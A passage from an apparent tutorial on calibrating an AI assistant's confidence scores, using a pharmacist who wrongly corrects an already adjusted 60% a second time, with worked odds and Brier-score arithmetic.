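Suppose the assistant has taken its record into account and moved from 90% to 60%. The pharmacist has read that it is overconfident, so she lowers the 60% again. How far she goes depends on how she remembers the correction:

- If she subtracts 30 points, she gets 30%.
- If she multiplies by two-thirds, because 60 is two-thirds of 90, she gets 40%.
- If she works with odds, she notes that the correction took them from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 2, a sixth of what they were. A sixth of 3 to 2 is 1 to 4, or 20%.

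All three results are below 50%, so on a yes-or-no question she would conclude that the drugs probably don't interact, and she would be right only 40% of the time. The assistant had already made a sound correction, and by repeating it she made a mediocre source less accurate than random guessing.

The second correction also cancels the improvement in the Brier score. At 60% confidence the score is 0.24, but at 30% it is

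0.24 + (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.33,

exactly what it was at 90%, before anyone corrected anything.

Her mistake was to apply the old record to a number it doesn't cover. The 400 answers show how often the assistant was right when it said 90%. It had never said 60%, so they don't show what its 60% is worth. For that, she needs a record of answers given after the correction. In general, whoever makes a correction should use the accuracy of answers as they arrive at that stage:

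P(correct | number received).

The same error can occur without any user. If the developers retrain the assistant so that it outputs 60% where it used to output 90%, but keep a calibrator that subtracts 30 points, the screen will show 30%. They need to refit the calibrator whenever they change the model or its prompt. The opposite error can also occur if the developers leave the number at 90% because they expect users to be sceptical, while users trust it because they assume the developers have already adjusted it.

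A short label, such as "60%, adjusted for past accuracy", would prevent most of these mistakes, because the pharmacist would know not to subtract anything more. If the screen also shows the original 90%, the number of past answers and the version of the assistant that gave them, she can correct the 90% for her own clinic instead of adjusting the 60% a second time.
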